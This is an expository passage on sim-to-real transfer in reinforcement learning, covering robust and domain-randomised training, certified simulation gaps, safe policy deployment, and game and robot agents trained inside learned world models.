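Unlike the monopolist, which could refit its model to its own sales, a robotics team often has to finish a policy before the robot has produced any data. Practice on a real robot is slow, and a bad policy can break the machine or hurt someone. In a simulator, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, and falls do no damage. The team then loads the policy onto a real robot whose physics may not match any setting of the simulator.

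### Where simulators and robots differ

Simulators usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid and simplify contact and friction to save computing time. Real materials bend, and friction changes with speed, so a gripper that holds an object firmly in simulation may let it slip in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many more differences. Simulated motors typically deliver the requested force at once, while real motors lag, have play in their gears and weaken as the battery drains. Simulated sensor noise is often drawn from a bell curve of fixed width, but real noise depends on light, temperature and motion, and errors can persist from one reading to the next.

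Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the difference between a policy's value in simulation and its value in reality. Making this gap small, which they describe as the aim of transfer, cannot be the whole aim. A robot that never moves gets no reward in either place, so its performance gap is zero, but its transfer loss may be the full value of the task.

Engineers can remove some of the differences directly. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy from the simulator CARLA to a full-size Ford van. In CARLA, the policy received a perfect overhead map, but the van had only a forward-facing camera. The van also responded differently to the same steering command because of its wheelbase, steering ratio and delays. The researchers converted the camera image into an approximate overhead map and the policy's outputs into physical commands. With about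 30 minutes of calibration and no real-world training data, the van drove through car-following, obstacle and stop-sign scenarios.

Some error always remains in a simulator, because nobody can measure every friction coefficient and delay exactly. A team can allow for this error by training a policy on a set of models instead of one.

### Preparing for the worst model

Max-min design chooses the policy whose value in its worst model is highest. Write J_M(π) for the value of policy π in model M, J(π) for its true value, and π_r for the max-min policy. If the true environment is one of the models, the true value cannot be below the lowest value in the set:

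J(π_r) ≥ min_M J_M(π_r)

The team can compute the right-hand side before the robot moves. The same reasoning limits the transfer loss. The worst-case value of π_r is at least as high as that of the truly best policy π*, so

J(π*) − J(π_r) ≤ J(π*) − min_M J_M(π*)

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which π* would do worse in its least favourable model than it does in reality.

Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked out how to apply this idea to Markov decision processes in 2005. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set of possible rows of transition probabilities instead of a single row. The value of a state satisfies

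V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′) V(s′)]

where p ranges over the permitted rows for s and a. Suppose the bus manager knows only that the wear probability is between 0.36 and 0.64. A good engine is worth more than a worn one, so the worst case is 0.64, and the manager can count on a value of at least 4.52 starting from a good engine. The true value is 5.34. The manager still keeps good engines and replaces worn ones, so caution distorts the forecast but costs nothing.

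This calculation picks the worst row separately for each state and action, so it can combine rows that do not occur together in any single environment. For example, a floor has one friction coefficient, but the calculation may use a low value when the robot brakes and a high value when it slides a box. The guarantee is still valid, but it is lower than it needs to be.

Caution can also lead to a much worse policy. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips. A slow trip earns 5 on any floor. A fast trip earns 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot drops its parcel. The floor never changes, but the team does not know whether it is slippery.

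| Policy | Total on a gripping floor | Total on a slippery floor | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Always fast | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Fast once, then whichever speed is better | 10,000 | 4,995 | 7,497.5 |

Max-min design selects "always slow", because a single fast trip to test the floor would lower the worst case from 5,000 to 4,995. The robot gives up 5,000 on a floor with good grip to avoid losing 5 on a slippery one. Adding models to the set makes it more likely to include the correct one, but may lower the guaranteed value and cannot raise it.

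### Training on many models at once

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different parameters, and usually maximises the average return across them instead of the worst return. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, hoping that real images would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. OpenAI used domain randomisation to train the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019.

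In the warehouse, the policy with the highest average makes one fast trip and then uses whichever speed is better. This requires memory, since the robot has to act on the result of the first trip. Han and Feng (2026) prove in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that a policy without any information about its environment cannot avoid a loss when two environments call for different actions in the same state. Suppose the right action is better by δ in each environment, and the policy takes the action that suits the first with probability p. On average, it loses (1 − p)δ in the first environment and pδ in the second, and one of these is at least δ/2 however long the policy is trained. For the warehouse robot, that is at least 2.5 per trip on one of the floors, or 2,500 over 1,000 trips.

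Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much a policy with memory can lose. They assume that the simulator has M versions, one of which exactly matches the real environment, and that training finds the policy with the highest average value over all versions. They also assume that a robot that chooses its actions well can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, so no experiment has permanent consequences. Without this last assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the number of steps the robot acts for.

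The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one that experiments and then exploits what it has learned. Suppose the simpler policy loses at most C in each of the M versions. The trained policy has at least as high an average value, so its average loss is at most C and its total loss over all versions is at most MC. No loss can be negative, so the loss in the real environment is also at most MC. In the warehouse, C is 5 and M is 2, so the limit is 10 out of a possible 10,000.

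What remains is to find a good simpler policy. If any two versions differ noticeably in at least one row of transition probabilities, the robot can visit the rows that tell them apart, rule out the wrong versions and then act optimally. The loss then grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. If some versions are nearly identical, the robot may never find out which one is real, but the loss is still at most a constant times

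D√(M³H ln(MH))

If we ignore the logarithm, the average loss per step halves when the robot acts four times as long. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do fundamentally better on long tasks, because for some sets of environments every policy loses at least a constant times √(DMH).

A parameter such as friction can take infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing the real one exactly is zero. The theorem for this case requires values to change smoothly near the real environment, and its main term is divided by the probability of drawing a simulated version close to the real one. If a team doubles the range of one evenly randomised parameter, that probability halves and the term doubles. Doubling the ranges of ten such parameters multiplies the term by 1,024. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot but weaken the guarantee, which is the same trade-off as in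 max-min design.

### One policy for ten quadrotors

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, is a hard test of this theory because it can crash while its policy is still adapting to how the drone responds. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one policy to fly almost any quadrotor. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, motor delays and thrust, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher policy for each. They then trained one student network to imitate all the teachers.

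The student's input does not identify the quadrotor it is flying, so to choose the right teacher's action, it has to infer the dynamics from how the quadrotor responds to its commands. It carries that information from one step to the next in a memory of 16 numbers. The network has only 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the available computing power even on the smallest quadrotors tested. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another 1.9 hours.

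They tested the student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without further training. On a figure-eight path flown in 10 seconds, the typical (root-mean-square) position error ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 metres and averaged 0.11. When the path was flown in 5.5 seconds, the error ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 metres and averaged 0.20. On this faster path, an existing policy trained specifically for one of the quadrotors, the Crazyflie, had an error of 0.17 metres. The general policy's error was 0.19 metres, so making one policy work for many quadrotors added about two centimetres of error. Two other neural-network policies had errors of 0.23 and 0.25 metres on the same path.

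Eschmann and colleagues also looked for evidence that the policy identifies the quadrotor it is flying. In simulated flights, a linear formula applied to the 16 memory values explained 95 per cent of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio, and its estimate improved during the flight. This shows that the memory contains information about this ratio, but not that the policy uses it. A real flight provided stronger evidence. When they rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the policy adjusted to the extra weight and returned the quadrotor to its original height.

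Chen and colleagues' bound is far too loose to predict this success. Even if ten steps were enough to get from any state to any other, the bound with 1,000 versions would exceed the highest possible return until the quadrotor had taken more than 10¹¹ steps, which is over 30 years of flight at 100 steps per second. The theory explains why memory helps, but engineers can't use it to work out how long a particular robot needs.

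The main problem on the real quadrotors was that several slowly bobbed up and down. These quadrotors got their speed readings directly from an external motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds, a delay the training had not varied. They concluded that delays in the flight software mattered more than errors in the physical parameters.

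Other departures from the training set did less harm than one might fear, given that the theorem offers no assurance when the true system is outside the set. The policy flew a quadrotor with a flexible frame and another with a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers, although every simulated quadrotor had a rigid frame and four identical propellers. In a different simulator, it kept control of a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, but with a large error in height. The highest ratio in training was 5.

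### Exploring when the simulator's best policy fails

Sometimes no version of the simulator is close enough to reality, and the policy fails on the real robot. The usual remedy is to keep training it there, with some randomness in its actions. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, by Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), shows why this can take too long to be feasible.

One example resembles a combination lock. The robot reaches the last decision only if it makes the same correct move at every step, and the simulator models everything correctly except what happens at the end. Because of that error, the simulator's best policy makes a different move throughout. If the lock needs 20 correct moves and the robot makes each one only by chance, it succeeds at most once in about a million trials. But the simulator correctly models the path to the last decision, so a policy trained there to explore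 can take the robot straight to it.

The general method trains a collection of policies in the simulator that together reach as many kinds of situation as possible. The robot runs them in the real world, adding random actions, and learns a new policy from the data. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real trials then grows only polynomially with the length of the task, if

largest row error ≤ λ/(64dHA³)

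The row error is half the total absolute difference between a row of the simulator's transition probabilities and the true row. H is the number of steps in a trial and A is the number of actions. The theorem assumes that d features of each state and action are enough to describe the transitions. λ measures how well exploration in the simulator can cover the least accessible combination of features. Jiang's simulator with 1,000 doors, which was wrong in only one place but did not reduce the number of trials needed, fails this condition by a wide margin because A is 1,000.

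If the condition holds, the robot can get as close to the best policy as its team wants, even if the remaining simulator error is large compared with that target. But the theorem's number of trials grows with the 16th power of H, and the condition is extremely strict. Because λ cannot exceed 1/d, the simulation lemma implies that the simulator's best policy, used directly, would lose less than 0.4 per cent of H, the highest possible return. Evidence that exploration can greatly improve a policy that fails badly therefore has to come from experiments.

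Wagenmaker and colleagues tested a Franka robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained for this task in simulation failed on the real arm, even when trained with randomised friction. The researchers also trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding them both for progress on the task and for behaving differently from one another. On the real arm, learning that started from the simulator's best policy and used it to collect data succeeded in none of six runs. Learning from data collected by the exploration policies succeeded in all six, because those policies moved the puck much more often and so produced more useful data. Six runs of one task are a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

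### Certifying the gap between two models

Engineers often design a controller with simple equations and then test it in a detailed simulator. For every state and command, a simulation-gap function gives an upper limit on how far the simulator's next state can be from the one the equations predict. The engineer then designs a controller that works for any disturbance up to that limit, which is again max-min design, with a set of models derived from data.

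Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, construct the function by running both the equations and the simulator from a grid of states and commands. They train a neural network to output values above the differences observed at those points. Between the points, they assume that the difference changes at a limited rate and add a margin for the largest change possible at that rate.

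This margin can be large. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot moves at most 0.3 units in each period, and the network's limit at the sampled points is at most 0.11 in one direction. With the reported values, the margin adds about 0.20 everywhere, which is two thirds of the longest possible move. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half, although the robot's state has only two coordinates. Halving the grid spacing takes four times as many states for two coordinates, and would take 16,384 times as many for an arm with seven joints, whose state includes seven angles and seven speeds.

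The method also assumes that the simulator always gives the same result from the same starting point. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports that a simulated robot using an earlier controller based on this assumption hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs when the simulator included random noise. The paper's new function therefore gives an upper limit on the difference between the equations' prediction and the simulator's average next state. Calculating this limit requires repeated runs at every grid point and a known limit on the variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, for example, 100 runs are enough to estimate the average at one grid point to within a centimetre with at least 99 per cent confidence.

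However, the proof applies that confidence figure to all grid points together, although the inequality behind it covers only one point at a time. The chances of error at thousands of points would have to be added up, and the method would then need many more repetitions. The proof also limits only the average next state, so individual runs could stray further.

Both papers certify how well the equations match the simulator but assume that the simulator closely matches the robot. The certification would therefore not detect a friction error in the simulator.

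### Testing a policy before it acts

Dejavu, a method introduced in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026), avoids this assumption by using data from the place where the policy will work. The method is for cases where a safe policy is already operating there and a simulator has produced a candidate to replace it. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost, such as the discounted number of times it enters a forbidden area, is below a set limit.

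Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost from the current policy's records. Suppose the current policy turns left 20 per cent of the time in some situation and the candidate would do so 30 per cent. A recorded left turn gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and any other action gets 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Dejavu multiplies each cost by the weights of all the actions up to that point. The average of these weighted costs equals the candidate's true expected cost, even though the candidate has never acted in the real environment.

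The test then computes an upper confidence limit on this cost, and the candidate takes over only if the limit is low enough. The team can check the limit as often as they like without invalidating it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as the candidate passes. To cover an endless series of candidates, the method divides a fixed probability of error among the tests. In the simplest version, successive tests get a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of that probability, fractions that add up to one. Tangri and Calliess allowed a total error probability of 7.5 per cent for the tests and 2.5 per cent for checking the initial policy, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10 per cent.

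This guarantee holds no matter how bad the simulator is. A poor simulator only wastes data, because it produces candidates that fail the test or pass it narrowly. When the estimates are noisy, halving the margin between a candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data needed.

The candidate also has to behave much like the current policy, because the weights of successive actions are multiplied. Twenty actions with a weight of 1.5 each give a combined weight of over 3,300, so a few records can dominate the estimate. The method requires a known cap on these weights, and it cannot assess an action that the current policy never takes. It also needs independent runs in an unchanging environment, so worn gears or a new floor would invalidate the guarantee. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a policy that passes may still have a serious accident in a single run.

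In tests on three benchmark tasks, Dejavu kept the average cost within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. One of those methods, a form of domain randomisation with a penalty for uncertain situations, needed separate tuning for each task. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. On two of the tasks, Dejavu could use up to ten million steps of operating data, which would take about 28 hours to collect at 100 steps per second. All three target environments were also simulators, with different settings, so the experiments did not include the friction, delays and sensor faults of a physical robot.

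## A game-playing agent trained only inside a learned world model

Engineers wrote the simulators that the robots in the last section trained in. When nobody can write down an environment's rules, or running them is too slow, a team can train a neural network on recordings of the environment and then train a policy inside that network. Researchers call the network a world model and the experience it generates imagined experience.

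In early work on this approach, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model and found that it exploited the model's errors. They countered this by making the model noisier. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) recounts this history and takes up the same problem in a much larger game, where only results in real games count.

### Ten heroes and a learned copy of their game

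The game is a multiplayer online battle arena from PufferLib, a reinforcement learning library. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map with three lanes and 22 towers. Waves of weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, advance along the lanes. A team wins by destroying the other team's main building, and a game with no winner after 6,000 time steps counts as not won. Kieto's policy controls all five heroes of one team and plays against a trained network that PufferLib distributes with the game.

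The world model describes each of the game's 206 units by numbers such as its position, its health and the time until it can use an ability again. It predicts the next step from these numbers and the actions of all ten heroes. Kieto first trained it on 2,000 recorded games played by the PufferLib network, scripted players and random players. During training, the model often continued from its own predictions, so it learned to handle its own errors. It learned movement, damage, healing, deaths and the fall of towers from data. Hand-written rules supply a few other things, such as when new creeps appear.

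The opponent in the imagined games is an almost exact copy of the real one, so any failure to transfer comes from the model's version of the game rather than a wrong idea of the opponent. It also matters that the model is given every hero's actions. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that a model trained without the opponent's actions cannot separate the rules of a game from the opponent's habits, so it describes the game only as played against that opponent.

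Each imagined episode lasts 1,400 steps, and the model runs on its own predictions throughout. Similar agents usually imagine 15 to 20 steps at a time. Kieto never updates the policy on data from the real game. It uses the real game to collect data for the model and to measure how often each version of the policy wins.

The reported win rates come from held-out games, whose random seeds were not used in any decision. This precaution is necessary because of the optimizer's curse. One policy won 45 per cent of the games that Kieto used to select it, but only 34 per cent of the held-out games.

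### From no wins to 70 per cent

At first, the agent trained in the model won no real games. The table shows how the win rate rose as Kieto changed the method, with each row adding to the changes in the row above.

| Training method | Real games won |
|---|---|
| Short imagined episodes with the game's own reward | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| Many processors training the policy in parallel | 5.7% |
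| Half the reward for experience, and other rewards adjusted | 33.7% |
| Model continually retrained on the policy's own games | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and an anchor to the best earlier policy | 70.2% |

The last figure is based on 421 wins in 600 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 66.4 to 73.7 per cent. The rows are separate experiments of different lengths, and some change two things at once, so the differences between them only roughly measure what each change contributed.

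Kieto got the largest improvement by halving the reward for experience, the points that make a hero stronger. Heroes gained experience too easily in the model, so the policy had learned to collect it rather than to win. This manual correction was possible only because Kieto knew about the model's error.

All the wins came from one side of the map, called radiant. Even the PufferLib network, playing against itself, never won from the other side, called dire. An untrained policy won none of its 300 games as radiant, so playing that side is not enough to win. But the trained policy learned almost nothing about defending the dire side. It lost there after about 1,290 steps, compared with 1,090 for a random policy and 2,270 for the PufferLib network.

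The PufferLib network is the better player even on the radiant side. Playing that side against itself, it won all 300 games in less than half the time the trained policy needed. A good policy can therefore attain a win rate of about 100 per cent, and the policy trained in the model falls 30 percentage points short of that.

### A collapse that nothing inside the model revealed

Before Kieto added the anchor, the policy in two runs improved with further training to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets in total. Cutting the learning rate to a sixth made each update smaller but did not increase the number of updates before the collapse. Kieto was already retraining the model on new games in both runs, so retraining alone did not prevent the collapse.

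Kieto compared real wins with several measurements from inside the model during the slower run's collapse. The correlation was 0.23 for imagined reward, 0.29 for imagined experience and 0.16 for imagined deaths. The strongest correlation among these measurements was −0.37, for the randomness of the policy's actions. Real kills and real deaths, however, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins. Kills and deaths both fell because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model penalised deaths and rewarded safely collected experience too highly, so avoiding fights scored well in the model.

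The three-way split of the transfer loss explains why imagined reward gave no warning. Imagined reward measures a policy's value in the model, whereas the loss depends on how far that value is from its true value in the real environment. Other internal measurements might do better. Some methods penalise a policy for entering situations where the model is uncertain, but Kieto did not report testing any measure of uncertainty.

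The anchor is the policy that has done best in real games so far. Kieto added a penalty to the training objective, equal to 0.3 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the anchor's action probabilities and the current policy's. The policy could still improve, but the penalty grew as it moved away from behaviour that had worked in the real game. A promising new policy had to play 300 real games from each side, and it replaced the anchor if it won at least nine more games than the anchor on the Radiant side.

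In a separate comparison with one run per variant, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and adding an anchor prevented it. With both changes, the main run needed no resets. Its anchor moved four times in 69 updates, and its win rate rose from 53 to 70 per cent.

This protection required many real games. Of the roughly 46,000 that the project's main loop played, about 38,000 were used to evaluate and select policies. No real game updated the policy directly, but real results shaped it through selection. Kieto therefore does not claim that the method saves real experience. Because kills and deaths tracked wins closely, Kieto suggests counting them in a few games per update instead. That would take fewer games, but the correlation was observed in one collapse and might not hold if the counts were used to decide which policies to keep.

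### Retraining the model where the policy goes

The first world model looked accurate on games like those it was trained on. It predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71 per cent of its predicted falls matched real ones. Kieto then tested it on 100 new games played by the final policy. It predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened, and only 29 per cent of its predictions were right. After 200 steps, its forecasts of heroes' and towers' health were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

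These errors favoured the policy, because towers that fall too easily make an attack look more effective than it is. They also occurred in situations that the policy now visited but the original recordings covered poorly.

Kieto's remedy follows Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, in which an agent alternates between collecting real experience, improving its model and practising in the model. Kieto's version runs all three steps at once. One group of processors trains the policy in the model while another retrains the model, taking a quarter of each batch of data from the policy's hundred most recent real games. An updated model replaces the old one about every seven minutes.

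On the same 100 games, the retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls, and 52 per cent of those predictions were right. Its average error in a hero's position after 200 steps fell from 22.8 to 9.7 map cells. Its forecasts of tower health were now better than assuming no change, but only by about 12 per cent.

To measure how much retraining the model helped, Kieto froze the old and retrained versions and trained policies in each, using the same method and starting policy. After 40 updates, policies from the old model won 49.0 per cent of real games and those from the retrained model won 58.2 per cent, a difference of 9.2 points (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 14.7). Each figure pools only two training runs, and the interval reflects chance in the games rather than differences between runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The full loop gained another 12 points,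 which Kieto could not attribute to any one cause.

Ross and Bagnell had shown in 2012 that an agent can reach a near-optimal policy through this kind of retraining, by repeatedly refitting its model to a mixture of exploratory data and data from its own policy. Some candidate model must fit the combined data well, though the true environment need not be among the candidates, and the exploration must cover the situations that a good policy visits. The two-price monopolist also refits its model to its own data, but it fails the first condition.

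### The policy's skills and the model's gaps

A policy trained inside a model can learn only from what the model simulates. Kieto compared the retrained model with the real game event by event over 64-step stretches, then recorded how the policy and the PufferLib network each played 20 real games.

| Event | Number in the model, relative to the real game | Trained policy in real games | PufferLib network in real games |
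|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | Destroys 9.95 towers per game | Destroys 6.2 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.84 deaths per kill |
| Stuns | 0.17 | A stun precedes 7% of kills | 26% |
| Healing | 0.91, but only 3% at the right moment | Each area heal reaches 0.13 allies | 0.83 allies |

The policy wins by pressuring towers all over the map while creeps do much of the damage. Its heroes are close to at least two teammates only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the PufferLib network, which sends all five heroes down the middle lane together. Coordinated fights depend on stuns and well-timed healing, and the world model reproduces neither. Heroes also survive too many fights in the world model, and in the real game the policy takes fights that get its heroes killed.

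Kieto concludes that the model's accuracy on each part of the game limits how well a policy can learn that part. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Training also rewarded damaging and destroying towers, which could by itself produce a policy that attacks towers. The policy from before the retraining loop already played in much the same way. It also died almost as often, although its training still included a penalty for dying, so the removal of that penalty does not explain the deaths. The model produces twice as many ability uses as the real game, yet the policy uses abilities about as often as the PufferLib network, which does not fit Kieto's explanation. Kieto proposes testing the explanation directly by improving how the model simulates stuns and deaths and seeing whether the policy starts fighting as a team.

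### How many steps to imagine

Kieto's long episodes go against the usual advice. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues recommended many short imagined episodes that start from states the agent has visited in the real environment. Errors then have only a few steps to build up, and the agent can still practise the later parts of a long task.

Their analysis bounds how far a policy's true value can fall below its value in this mixed scheme. The agent first follows its old policy in the real environment, then follows the new policy π for k steps in the model. Write J(π) for the true value, J_k(π) for the value in the mixed scheme and R for the largest reward. Then

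J(π) ≥ J_k(π) − 2R × [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

Here ε_m is the model's average one-step error on the states the old policy visits, and ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Both are measured as half the total absolute difference between probabilities.

The first two terms shrink as k grows, because the scheme relies less on the old policy. The last term grows, because the model's errors have more steps to accumulate. Each additional imagined step lowers the first two terms by a total of γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) but raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is at least twice as much. The sum is therefore smallest at k = 0, so taking the bound literally would mean not using the model at all.

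Janner and colleagues traced this to an overly pessimistic assumption about how quickly the model gets worse as the policy changes. They measured the deterioration and found that it was slower for models trained on more data. If ε′ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, the bound becomes

J(π) ≥ J_k(π) − 2R × [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + kε′/(1−γ)]

Now another step helps as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε′. If γ is 0.99, the policies differ by at most 0.1 (ε_π), and the model error (ε′) is 0.05, the best length is 69 steps. It falls to 11 steps if the model error is 0.09, and to zero if the error is 0.1 or more.

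The formula shows why a better model justifies longer episodes, but it guarantees very little. In the 69-step case with rewards of at most 1, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690, but no policy can be worth more than 100. The practical method, which combined short episodes with several models trained on different samples of the data, did much better than this suggests. It learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods without a model.

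Kieto's result is consistent with the warning about long episodes. After 200 steps, the retrained model already misplaced heroes by almost ten cells on average, so a 1,400-step episode could not follow any particular real game. The policy probably transferred because its strategy depended on rough regularities, such as how often towers fall under pressure, and the model got those nearly right.

### Diamonds from recordings alone

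Kieto could always collect more real games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) studies the harder case where an agent has a fixed set of recordings and may not act in the real environment until the final test. The agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player must gather wood and stone, make progressively better tools and then dig in the right places.

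The recordings contained 2,541 hours of people playing, along with the actions they took. Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model to predict the video, then trained a policy to imitate the players on 20 smaller tasks. Finally, they trained the policy further on these tasks inside the model, starting from situations in the recordings. In the real game, a fixed sequence of task prompts guided the agent towards diamonds.

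Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 one-hour games and was the first agent to find them after learning only from recordings. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice inside the world model also worked better than imitation using the same world model, especially for the harder steps.

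Two training choices limited model exploitation. The training objective penalised the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, much as Kieto's anchor does. This keeps the agent near situations that the recordings cover, since it cannot collect data in new ones. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra examples of success that they used to train the policy, because a model trained on too many successes would have predicted success too often.

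People who attempted 16 tasks inside the world model completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model that Hafner and colleagues tested this way. But the model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Physical robots

In robotics, a learned model can replace both a hand-built simulator and much of the practice on a real machine. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for six tasks on real robot arms, including precise insertion and handling soft objects with two arms. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands.

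They first trained the policy to imitate 100 demonstrations of each task. They then recorded 120 real attempts at each task, trained a world model on them, and trained the policy inside it for 50 updates without collecting more real data. Average success rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent (from 47 to 67 of 120 trials), with gains on all six tasks. A test on two simulated tasks suggests that training in the world model improved the policy more than learning directly from the same data would have. With the same amount of interaction and random starting positions, direct learning reached 69 and 79 per cent success, while training in the world model reached 92 and 94 per cent.

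A longer task, packing a phone into a box in four stages over about 700 control steps, supports the case for short imagined episodes. When the model simulated the whole task, objects drifted or vanished, and it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Zhou and colleagues therefore started imagined episodes from recorded states at the beginning of each stage. The table shows the results of 20 real trials per method.

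| Training method | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30% |
| Whole task imagined, reward for finishing it | 50% |
| Whole task imagined, reward for each stage | 55% |
| Single stages imagined, early stages practised more often | 20% |
| Single stages imagined, all practised equally | 75% |

Shortening the episodes was not enough. The method with 20 per cent success also used short episodes, but it practised each stage only as often as the robot would have reached it in a full attempt. It completed the last stage in 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 when all stages got equal practice. With so few trials, the difference between 55 and 75 per cent could be due to chance.

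*WoVR+* also tested whether success in the model predicts success on the robot, and found a correlation of 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. Zhou and colleagues measured this before they used the model for reinforcement learning, so it does not show that the agreement holds once a policy has trained to score well in the model. The result therefore may not conflict with Kieto's finding that imagined reward had almost no relation to real wins.

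Gains on physical robots can be much smaller. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven world models and three kinds of reward to train policies for two simulated tasks. All 42 combinations of model, reward and task beat imitation alone. On the bell-pressing task, the best policy succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for imitation and 87.3 per cent for training in the true simulator. These are the best scores during training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

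On a physical robot that had to lift a bottle, a policy trained by imitation completed 10 per cent of the task on average. Policies trained in the two best world models completed 25 and 30 per cent. These figures include credit for partly completed attempts, so they are not success rates. Each test had only 10 to 20 trials, and Jin and colleagues describe the tests as preliminary.

### Why accurate predictions do not ensure good control

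Developers usually train a world model to predict the next observation, so choosing the one that predicts best is natural. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tests this way of choosing in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, which learns a compact description of images and predicts how that description changes. In the test environment, a dot has to move between points in two rooms joined by a door. A planner uses the model to search for actions predicted to bring the dot close to the goal.

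Singh compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, including the one its developers had released. The table shows each version's error divided by the error of assuming that nothing moves, so a value below 1 means the model does better than that assumption. The distance to the goal is the number of video frames between start and goal in a recorded episode.

| One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
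|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models that predicted better also planned better for nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models left the dot further from the goal on average than random actions did, because their plans overshot. Extra time helped the least accurate model most, because its plans had been moving the dot in the right direction but running out of steps.

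Something other than accuracy may have caused the reversal. The two models that overshot used three video frames to make each prediction, while the other used one. Each version also came from a single training run. Singh suggests that an accurate model might make the planner commit to more extreme actions, but did not test this. Still, a developer who selected the model with the lowest one-step error would have made a poor choice for distant goals.

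Image quality can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is for robotics. Jin and colleagues extended several video models to predict touch-sensor readings. By one standard measure of image similarity, Genie Envisioner predicted the touch readings better than Vidar, scoring 0.46 to Vidar's 0.28. But a robot controller using Vidar succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts to insert a plug, while one using Genie Envisioner never succeeded. In a separate comparison, commercial video generators made the best-looking videos, but models built for robotics predicted the paths of moving objects more than three times as accurately.

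As in the grid world with the key and the door, a model with a low average error can still make the one mistake that determines whether the policy succeeds, such as a wrong prediction at the moment of contact. Kieto therefore recommends testing a model on games the policy itself plays, separately for each kind of event. MuZero addresses part of the problem by training its model to predict rewards and values instead of images.

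### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the reward

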